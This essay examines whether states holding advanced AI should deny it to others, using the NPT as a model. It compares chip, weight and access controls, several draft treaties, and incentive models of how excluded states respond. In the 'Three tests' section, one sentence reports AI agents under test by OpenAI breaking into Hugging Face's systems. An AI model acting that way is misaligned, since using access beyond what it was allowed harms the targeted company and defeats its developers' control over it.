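# Should an arms control regime deny AI capabilities to states that lack them?

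## The proposal and the nuclear treaty it is modelled on

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some proposals for controlling these systems would let the states that have them keep them and bar other states from acquiring them. These proposals are modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while every other member promised never to acquire them. The question is whether states that have advanced AI may, and should, make a similar agreement to keep it from states that lack it.

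Advanced AI means systems at or near the best level that any developer has reached at the time, so a state can own a copy of a model that led the world two years ago and still lack advanced AI. Denial is a rule or practice that keeps a state from acquiring advanced AI, and an excluded state is one that such a rule would bar. Denial is one form of nonproliferation, which means policy to stop a technology from spreading to new holders.

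### Two policies that go by the same name

Keeping AI from terrorists and criminals is a different policy from denying it to states. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced talks with China to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor's *Debatable* reported. The worry at the time, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, was that criminal or terrorist groups would use Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, to disrupt the financial system. Nearly every government can support this aim, since none has to give anything up for it. The usual argument for it is that threats of retaliation do not deter terrorist groups, because they hold no territory against which a victim could retaliate, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Nonproliferation* explains. That argument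 does not apply to Brazil or Germany, which do hold territory, so a case for denying them advanced AI needs some other ground. Bessent has defended denial too, telling a committee of Congress in September 2026 that making sure "other countries do not have access to those advanced chips is very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

The other policy is to limit AI development everywhere, including in the leading states. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it soon, have drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations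 (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling would bind the United States and China along with everyone else. The plan still includes some denial, because members would refuse chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside. But such a state could gain access by joining and accepting the same ceiling as the leaders, whereas a state without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT accepts a prohibition that does not bind the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

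### Horizontal spread and vertical growth

Nuclear specialists call the spread of weapons to states that had none horizontal proliferation, and the enlargement or improvement of existing arsenals vertical proliferation. Governments have had far more success limiting horizontal proliferation. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, points out in Asterisk that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 aimed at each other at the end of the Cold War.

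Denial addresses only horizontal spread, but vertical growth can cause horizontal spread. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) gives the example of North Korea, whose growing arsenal adds to public pressure in South Korea for a South Korean bomb, especially where people doubt that the United States would risk itself to defend them. This problem may well be worse with AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) compare the two technologies in *AI and the A-bomb*, and one of the features they list as peculiar to AI is that its advantages "don't plateau". A state that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains comparatively little from another thousand warheads. If AI has no such ceiling, an excluded state falls further behind every year that the holders keep building, which gives it more and more reason to break the rule.

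### What suppliers can withhold

A supplier is any state or company able to provide chips, models or access to models. Suppliers can refuse each of these separately, and each refusal blocks a different activity by an excluded state.

The most tangible of these is chips. Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, comes from specialised processors, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Scher and his co-authors price sixteen H100s, a data-centre chip made by the US company Nvidia, at about $500,000 in 2025. A state without a large stock of chips cannot train an advanced model at home or run one for a large population, though it may still be able to rent computing power. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes prosecutions for smuggling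 and complaints from US lawmakers that Chinese firms rent computing power in third countries. An export control is a national law requiring permission to provide foreigners with listed goods, software or access. If it covers only the shipping of chips, it does not prevent this kind of rental.

Refusing to supply chipmaking machines works more slowly but lasts longer, because it stops a state from making its own chips to replace the imports it has lost. Scher and colleagues think that if the world scrapped its existing chips and the industry that produces them, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for advanced AI. A single excluded state would have an easier time, since it could still buy or smuggle chips from elsewhere.

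Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it, and keep using it after relations with the supplier break down. Withholding the weights prevents this only as long as everyone who has them withholds them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can then do very little to prevent a model's spread, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. They noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download.

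A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet. Such access is the easiest thing to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside the country or out, from two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. US controls had for years concentrated on chips and tools, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted. Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier US export control on a particular frontier model. Losing access stops a state's citizens and companies from using a model, but it does not stop the state from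 training its own. It does make it harder to use distillation, a shortcut in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Know-how is the hardest thing to withhold, and it matters because better methods make up for missing chips. Scher's team cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state with only 1/k of the computation that an existing model required could match that model after t = ln k / ln 3 years, which is about two years if it has a tenth of the computation and about four if it has a hundredth. This calculation assumes that the new methods reach the excluded state, and it measures the time to reach a fixed level of capability, which the leaders will have passed by then. Still, it suggests that withholding chips while research circulates freely would delay a state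 by a few years. Scher's team would restrict research as well as chips, and they argue that this is practicable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

### Who has advanced AI now

The United States and China host most developers of advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 almost matched the leading US models. In 2024 the two countries also controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute, according to Klyman and Piliero.

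Denial could therefore mean two different things. If the United States and China acted together, the excluded states would be the rest of the world, including close US allies. If the United States acted with its allies, the principal target would be China, which already has capable developers and its own chip industry. Many arguments for or against one version do not apply to the other.

The two governments have so far agreed on much less than either. Bessent described their dialogue on "superintelligence" in a speech of 10 November, carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue covers methods for testing models and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It restrains neither side's development and has no means of verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around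 AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as confidence-building rather than arms control.

### The NPT, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven articles. Seven of them contain the bargain that an AI version would have to copy or replace.

A declassified US government paper on the draft treaty, held by the National Security Archive, describes Articles I and II as the treaty's core. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and may not help any state without them to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the other members undertake not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. An AI treaty would need to forbid something as definite and recognisable as a bomb. What counts as "advanced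 AI" changes as the leaders progress, so negotiators would have to define it by something an inspector could measure, such as a quantity of training compute.

**Article III** requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that the state keeps to permitted uses. The nuclear-weapon states accept no such duty. The article's second paragraph bars all members, including the nuclear-weapon states, from exporting nuclear material and specialised equipment unless safeguards will apply. That clause would matter a good deal for AI because it covers states that supply a key input but lack the finished technology.

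Safeguards work for nuclear energy partly because highly enriched uranium and plutonium are a physical bottleneck in making bombs. Robichaud thinks compute is the most likely counterpart in AI, since inspectors can locate and observe large clusters of chips. But he says it is hard to tell whether a cluster's owner is using it for good or ill, and that experts do not yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe.

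In return, Article IV preserves members' "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires those able to help others develop it to do so. The comparison with AI is weakest here. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so suppliers can provide reactors while withholding the means to make a bomb. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An excluded state would then want, in return for accepting limits, largely the same technology it was agreeing to give up. Benefit sharing, which means giving excluded states some of a technology's gains in exchange for accepting limits, would have to offer something less than the technology itself, perhaps older models or supervised access to current ones.

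Even in the nuclear case, Article IV has the drawback of allowing hedging, in which a state builds the means to acquire a forbidden capability quickly without yet breaking the rule. A member may enrich uranium under inspection and come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon, to use a phrase published in Asterisk.

**Article VI** commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. It is the treaty's only provision on the growth of existing arsenals, and it sets no deadline and no number of warheads. Members still disagree over it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) notes that the treaty's 2026 review conference closed without an agreed document.

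Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. The other members cannot easily move the date, because Article VIII gives every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty a veto over amendments. A nuclear test is a single event with a date, but AI has no equivalent. If negotiators set a level of capability as the threshold for permitted holders, falling costs would soon allow many states to reach it. If they listed the permitted states by name, they would have to justify excluding all the others.

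**Article X** lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty was originally due to run for 25 years, but in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. For AI, the withdrawal clause affects what suppliers could safely offer as a benefit, because a state that leaves loses online access to a foreign model as soon as the supplier switches it off, but keeps any weights and chips already on its soil.

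### Three tests

Denial would reduce some harms, because fewer governments could misuse advanced AI and thieves would have fewer places to steal it from. But other harms start with those who already have the technology. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. Denying AI to every other country would not have prevented this. Denial would also harm excluded states by depriving them of whatever medicine, research and defence against cyberattack the technology would have given them.

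A ban can last because states are unable to break it or because they choose not to. Robichaud argues that the nuclear ban has lasted mainly by choice, since countries of modest means could have built the bomb and the great majority decided it was not worth it. If an AI regime relied only on states being unable to acquire the technology, it would be only as strong as the controls of its least strict supplier. A regime that relied on choice would have to make abstaining attractive, even though AI is useful in almost every part of an economy.

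*Would it be fair?* When the UN General Assembly voted on the NPT in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it and 21 states abstained, including Argentina, Brazil, France and India, according to the roll published by the IAEA. The abstentions are weak evidence about fairness, since several of those states had nuclear ambitions of their own. The complaint of unfairness has nonetheless returned with AI. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, called for common standards and for the United Nations to consider a body similar to the IAEA. Neither the United States nor China signed. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, warns that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities in international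 rules". It is aimed at American policy towards China, but Kenya or India could make the same complaint about a deal between the United States and China. To answer it, the states that have the capabilities would have to offer terms that an excluded state could reasonably accept, such as limits on themselves, a real share of the gains, or a way for new states to qualify. The NPT promises limits on the nuclear states but sets no date, provides a share of the gains through Article IV, and has no way for new states to qualify.

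## What the published proposals and draft treaties would forbid, and to whom

Only one of the published plans is mainly meant to keep other states from building advanced AI. The rest target terrorists or superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly every mental task) but end up excluding some states too. A state that cannot buy the chips may not care much whether the plan was meant to exclude it.

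### A club of great powers

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a regime they call NPT+. A few major powers would keep developing the most capable systems and stop everyone else from doing so. These powers would agree among themselves on norms for using the technology, and would compensate the states they excluded with economic development aid and perhaps online access to the models through an API.

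The club could keep outsiders out in several ways. One government can act alone, as the United States has with its chip controls, which work because foreign semiconductor companies depend on American design software. Several governments can coordinate their export rules without a treaty, as the 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for weapons and their precursors. Or the members can write a treaty under which the excluded states take on duties of their own, such as not building the restricted systems and admitting inspectors. The choice matters a good deal to the excluded states, because they can ask for something in return for signing a treaty, while members can impose export rules without their consent and without offering them anything.

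Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this approach the only multilateral way of governing powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. Much of their argument rests on a list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, in which they find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear case because the major powers already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts at the time expected germ weapons to add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Soviet Union also violated the convention. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricted where states could deploy nuclear weapons but left them free to develop more, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable.

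This history shows that great powers would rather restrict others than themselves. It is weaker evidence that restricting others would work for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note that only specialists handle the inputs to nuclear technology, while ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices, and they find it unclear what kind of denial could work for a technology so widely used.

There are good reasons to think that a club of leading states that denies a capability to others would be easier to set up than a limit on everybody. It leaves the leaders' advantage intact, so they have little to fear from signing. Cheating by an outsider also harms them less, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons shifts the balance of power far less than the first did. And monitors can watch goods crossing borders instead of activity inside another country's laboratories. For AI, a shared ledger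 of chips, or GPS trackers fitted to them, might do much of this monitoring.

Their doubts are mostly about AI itself. NPT+ depends on outsiders being able to enjoy the benefits without holding the technology or its riskier inputs. A regime that restricts chips would, they expect, be difficult or impossible to build if the chips that a national economy runs on were also good enough for advanced AI. This could happen if developers learned to run advanced models on ordinary processors, which matter far more to the economy than specialised AI chips.

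Another doubt is whether the club's own members would act safely. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on cuts because extra warheads had become worth little to either. If AI developers reach a similar point, where a more powerful but riskier system offers only a modest gain, a small club might be enough for safety. If riskier systems keep offering large gains, the members will keep taking risks, and having fewer members would reduce the danger without removing it. Partial denial could even make things worse, because a state that has little compute and faces a serious military threat may be the least willing to spend any of that compute on safety.

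Clubs of this kind also tend to weaken over time. Excluded states resent the economic cost, the members' own companies want to sell to them, and members excuse violations by friendly states. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee Western governments had used to keep technology from the communist bloc. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude, surprisingly but plausibly, that non-proliferation may take more effort to maintain as the risk of catastrophe shrinks, because members have less fear to keep them cooperating.

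Giving excluded states access to the economic benefits would soften the division of the world into "haves" and "have-nots", but according to the paper, there is probably no way to avoid a stratified international system if only some nations may hold the technology. NPT+ also has no rule by which an excluded state could qualify for admission. The paper compares NPT+ with the alternatives and concludes that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

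### Plans aimed at rogue actors

A government could try to avoid this division by denying AI only to terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose something close to this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, in the worst case, by striking its data centres. Rogue actors are harder to predict, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes limiting what they can do instead of trying to change what they intend.

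They would do this at three points in the supply of AI. One is chips, and they want governments to treat the best ones like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would supervise the scrapping of old ones. By timing signals from several landmarks, a chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Its firmware could then shut it down if it left the permitted area.

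Companies would guard model weights against theft by hackers and insiders, and governments would agree never to allow the open release of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies would also train models already in use to refuse dangerous requests, and would check customers' identities before unlocking sensitive abilities. A virologist with a legitimate need could still get access.

None of this forbids Kenya or Peru to build a data centre. It is less clear whether the plan would spare weak states, because officials would have to track every high-end chip, including those in Nairobi. Tracking alone need not restrict use, and the IAEA tracks uranium in many countries that are free to use it. But some of the measures go further. Under one suggested measure, chips would need regular cryptographic approval from the provider to keep working. A state that imports ordinary chips can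 keep using them after a quarrel with the supplier. If its chips needed fresh approval every month, the supplier's government could cut it off by withholding approval, even over a dispute that had nothing to do with terrorism.

The definition of a rogue actor is also loose. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate smuggling with a facility in Singapore that obtains chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China, which is neither a terrorist group nor a weak state. In discussing deterrence, they worry about "rogue regimes" as well as extremist factions, and want to keep decisions with "more responsible states". The government that issues the licences would probably decide which regimes are rogue.

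Even if that government acted in good faith, the barrier would stop weak states more reliably than strong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting weights against a superpower is implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and removing them would drive talent abroad. They aim only for security that would stop well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders. That would also stop most governments without a large intelligence service, such as Peru's, while China might still steal the weights.

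The ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models would apply to everyone, but states that cannot train their own models would lose more from it. The proposal's nonproliferation chapter includes no payment or guaranteed access for these states. They would gain the same protection against terrorists as everyone else.

Such a system could be fair if every government willing to account for its chips could receive them under published criteria, and if a supplier could disable chips only on evidence of diversion. That would require an authority the main supplier does not control, but Hendrycks and colleagues build their licensing system on existing US agencies such as the Bureau of Industry and Security.

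The Wire China reports that Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in The New York Times that US controls on chip exports to China have failed. He called for the two countries to strike a deal on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. According to *Op-Ed*, a published summary of the article, he wants an AI equivalent of the NPT, in which the United States would scrap its chip controls in return for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from rogue actors. He argues that Chinese companies have got round the controls by renting data centres abroad, combining older chips and quickly copying US advances, so their models trail American ones by only months.

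The comparison with the NPT is loose, since the NPT restricts states and Mallaby's target is rogue actors. The joint strategy would depend on how strictly China policed its own exports, because Chinese companies could resell chips once the United States stopped restricting their sale to China.

### An equal ban that shuts out non-members

A treaty could instead put the same ceiling on everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss this option as "verifiable limits" and doubt that great powers would accept it. For example, a state cannot show inspectors its cyberweapons without ruining them, because they depend on secrecy. They also worry that a ceiling would keep competitors close together, leaving many states within reach of the next advance and tempted to cheat.

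The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sets a common ceiling on training, is the most detailed plan of this type. Its first article bans superintelligence for everyone. It also lets only members own or operate the chips and chipmaking plants that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, denying them to outsiders "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

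Because of the ban, a state that stays out of the treaty loses its supply of chips, even if it has no interest in superintelligence and only objects to the inspections. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so the drafters limit the inputs to training well below any level they think dangerous. Such a limit works only if someone can check it, and inspectors can enter only countries that have agreed to admit them, which in practice means members. Any large stock of chips elsewhere would go unwatched, and the drafters think a single unwatched project could kill everyone. They estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years.

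Under the draft treaty, exports of AI chips to non-members would carry a presumption of denial. Members would also need specific authorisation to send non-members other advanced chips. The draft defines "advanced" as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary smartphones. Non-members could still rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring, or use models hosted there. The commentary lists a ban on both as an option for later.

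Members accept strict limits too. They must move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s into a declared site within 120 days. The number comes from a calculation of how long a run would take on the chips left unwatched:

time = C / (n × r × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the run, n the number of chips, r the speed of each, and u the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Sixteen H100s, each capable of about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second and running at half speed, perform 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to complete a run of 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which is long enough to deter most people.

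This margin shrinks as methods improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, work that takes two years now would take about 27 days in three years. The draft therefore limits research and allows its technical body to lower the thresholds.

The ban is much less equal among members than the common ceiling suggests, because it applies only to new training and members may keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above the ceiling by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so a new member could use those. It could not train an equal of the closed ones, and under another article of the agreement, members gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. The United States and China would keep their best existing models while nobody else could lawfully build their equal, and the longer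 the negotiations took, the better those models would be. The ban therefore partly fits the definitions of both denial and a common limit, since every state faces the same rule but the rule freezes an unequal position.

Control of the system would also be unequal. The council that governs the agreement would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would appoint the head of the technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. An Indian laboratory planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The technical body would share information about the run with both governments.

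A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so either power could block one on its own soil, though each would also monitor the other with its own intelligence services. The council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. To partly compensate them, the council members would pay the whole regular budget.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a fairer constitution for the same ban. The drafters' colleagues wrote it, and it appears on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the extinction risk. It has almost the same rule against outsiders and the same ceiling on training, but every member has a vote in a general conference, which sets policy and elects ten of the council's fifteen seats, spread across regions. The other five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council decides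 most matters, including surprise inspections, by majority, so no single state has a veto. An international agency approves training runs, and if it fails to answer within 30 days, the laboratory may go ahead unless the agency has asked for more time. The agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation.

The version by Scher and colleagues is more realistic about which two governments would have to want an agreement, and it can change faster. But a middle power deciding whether to join would have good reason to prefer the companion draft.

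The enforcement rules for a state that stays outside the treaty are much the same as those for a member caught cheating. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could use "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Under the draft, members would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, so they could consider a non-member that trained a large model for medical research a lawful target. They would also promise not to treat such a strike as aggression.

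But the state under attack would not have made that promise. The drafters appeal to the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that a training run in their own country was an armed attack.

Leaving the treaty would be harder than leaving the NPT. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice instead of three and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to protective actions afterwards. These terms would prevent a state from building up its capacity under the treaty and then leaving with it, as an NPT member can. They would also make joining close to irreversible, which may deter the states that already distrust the two leaders.

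The drafters expect nearly all states to join if the United States and China do. The agreement would offer them security, access to infrastructure for permitted uses, and the right to hold chips without being attacked. Some of these are real benefits, but the last only removes a threat that the agreement itself creates.

Enforcing the exclusion looks easier for large projects than for small ones. One Dutch company makes all the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. China's growing chip industry is less of a problem for this plan than for American export controls, because the plan assumes that China takes part.

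### Entry by certificate, or a monopoly for everyone

The harsh treatment of outsiders comes from fear that a single project could cause a catastrophe. A regime aimed at more ordinary dangers could admit states on easier terms. Robert Trager, a proponent of NPT+, has also proposed, with other co-authors, certifying states that meet international oversight standards and restricting trade with those that do not. An uncertified state could still develop AI, but it would lose customers and perhaps suppliers. Unlike NPT+ and the NPT, this plan would give every state a way to qualify.

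Governments already do something like this in civil aviation, shipping and parts of finance, where they tie market access to compliance with international standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such arrangements could help bridge the divide between "haves" and "have-nots" in civilian AI. They do not think these would stop a military race, since a defence ministry that builds AI for its own use has no export market to lose. A poor country might also fail certification because it lacked trained regulators, even though nobody there was building anything dangerous. Much would depend on who wrote the standards and whether richer members helped the others meet them.

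In 2025, after reviewing earlier plans, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would also regulate conduct. It would require audits of any development above a compute threshold and let a network of national AI safety institutes pause work they judged too risky. Such a rule would affect the leaders first, because they are the ones above the threshold.

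A treaty could also take advanced AI away from all states and give it to a common institution. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a US government study, proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and thorium, including the mines, because the study group had concluded that inspection alone could never provide security. The plan failed, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is worth reconsidering. A body that controlled the supply of advanced chips would not have to examine what each state was computing, because nobody else would have a significant number of them. The ban would apply equally to all states, and all would have a claim on what the body produced.

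The danger is that a few states would take control of it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries of the Global South to hesitate for this reason. They suggest requiring digital keys from several major powers for training runs, or choosing a site so exposed that any major power could destroy it. These safeguards would reassure the United States and China, but Indonesia, for example, would have neither a key nor the means to destroy the site. They also consider a version in which the United States and the European Union pool their resources and get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. For the states left behind, that seems no different from the club.

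### The plans side by side

| Plan | Whom it would bar | From what | Who would enforce it | What a barred state would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | States outside a small club of major powers | Developing the most capable AI | Club members, mainly through export controls and inducements | Development aid and perhaps access through an API |
| Nonproliferation to rogue actors (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Terrorists and, in places, "rogue regimes" | High-end chips, dangerous weights and unsafe uses of models | Export licensing agencies, chip providers and AI companies | No stated compensation |
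| AI equivalent of the NPT (Mallaby) | Rogue actors | Advanced AI | The United States and China jointly | The stated concession, an end to chip controls, goes to China |
| MIRI draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Everyone from superintelligence; non-members from chips | Training above 10^24 operations; for non-members, also chips and chipmaking equipment | A council of the United States and China, and members acting on their own | The option of joining under the same ceiling |
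| Companion draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | As in the MIRI draft | The same ceiling, and chips for non-members | An international agency under a fifteen-seat council | The option of joining, with a vote |
| Certification (Trager and co-authors) | States without a certificate | Trade with certified states | Governments of certified states | A chance to qualify |
| International monopoly (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | All states | Building the most capable AI independently | A common international body | A share in what the body produces |

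## Incentive models: how states respond when they are excluded

An excluded state will compare what a plan offers it with what it could get some other way. Economists and political scientists have built models of this comparison, mostly for nuclear weapons. The models treat a government as one actor weighing gains against losses, so they leave out elections, prestige and quarrels between ministries. But they show which quantities a decision is likely to depend on. The numbers in the examples below were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates.

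### Five responses

An excluded state can accept the ban and take whatever the leading states offer in return. It can refuse and try to build advanced AI openly. It can sign the agreement, collect the benefits and build in secret. It can hedge by acquiring data centres and hiring engineers for permitted work, knowing it could switch them to forbidden work within months. Or it can look for a patron, a leading state that will share its AI or protect it in return for loyalty, much as Norway gave up the nuclear option under NATO's protection.

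Governments can switch from one response to another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how would-be nuclear states hedge when detection is strong and hide when it weakens. If detection suddenly improves, a state that is already hiding may pause, give up, or sprint for the bomb before anyone can stop it. Better inspection therefore doesn't always make states comply once they have started to cheat.

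Hedging would be cheaper with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that builds an enrichment plant mainly to keep its options open has to pay for a plant it may not need, while a data centre can earn revenue from the day it opens. A state can also use a hedge to bargain. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), a US think tank, studied states that used nuclear technology to win concessions from the United States and described a dilemma they face: the more convincingly a government threatens to build a bomb, the less anyone believes that it would stop in return for concessions. Its position is strongest when it has just become able to produce the material for a bomb, because its threat is then credible and it can still make a believable promise to stop.

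The patron option depends on rivalry between the leading states, which gives each a reason to recruit followers. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (Minnich, 2025) cites research that links sharper competition between states to waves of technology adoption, and notes that both Cold War superpowers tried to industrialise their allies. *The Power of Non-Superpowers* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2022) models two superpowers that attract followers by providing goods that only members of their club can use. In the model, smaller states form coalitions before joining a club, and their choices affect what the superpowers do and how large each club becomes. This suggests that excluded states could get better terms by negotiating together.

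A middle power may ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this choice the "Vassal's Wager". The danger is that the superpower may stop needing its allies.

### When accepting is worth more than building

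Take a state that is choosing between accepting the ban and refusing it in order to build. Accepting is at least as good if

p·b + s ≥ q·v − c − k

On the left, b is the value of the promised benefits, p is the chance that they arrive, and s is the security the state gains because its rivals are holding back too. On the right, v is the value of having advanced AI, q is the chance that an attempt to build it succeeds, c is the cost of the attempt, and k is the penalties the state should expect, such as lost trade or sabotage.

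Let v = 100, q = 0.5, c = 20 and k = 10. Building is then worth 50 − 20 − 10 = 20. If b = 30, p = 0.8 and s = 5, accepting is worth 24 + 5 = 29, so the state should accept. But this result depends heavily on trust. If p drops below 0.5, accepting is worth less than 20 and the bargain fails, even though the leaders' promises haven't changed. If the state suspected its rivals of cheating, so that s fell to zero, p would have to be at least two-thirds for the state to accept.

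The leaders could try to offset distrust by promising more. At p = 0.4, for example, benefits worth 37.5 would be enough. But a government that already doubts the promise may doubt a larger one even more.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) has a similar condition in its model of the NPT as a contract between the nuclear powers and everyone else. A state joins if the payment it receives is at least the value of arming minus both the cost of arming and the sanction for staying out. Verdier assumes that all promises are credible, which sets p at 1, and that everyone knows how much each state stands to lose.

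The nuclear powers in this model do best by dividing the other states into three groups. States that give up little get one standard treaty, because negotiating once takes less effort, even if some of them get more than they needed to agree. States that give up more also get separate deals, such as a security guarantee (a stronger state's promise to defend them). A few states would demand so much that the nuclear powers leave them out and punish them. For AI, this last group would probably include some of the states most able to build advanced systems, and therefore some of those the leading AI states most want to stop.

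### When honesty is worth more than cheating

Getting a state to sign doesn't ensure that it will comply, so Verdier adds a separate condition for honesty. Let a be the payment for joining, w the value of arming after subtracting its cost, u the chance that a cheat escapes detection, and f the penalty if inspectors catch it. An honest state gets a. A cheat gets w, keeps the payment with probability u, and suffers the penalty with probability 1 − u. Honesty is at least as good if

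a ≥ w + u·a − (1 − u)·f

which rearranges to

a + f ≥ w / (1 − u)

Suppose w is 30. The payment and the penalty together must then come to at least 37.5 if inspectors miss one cheat in five, and at least 150 if they miss four in five. Small clusters of chips are hard to find, so a treaty banning small training runs would need very generous benefits or very harsh penalties.

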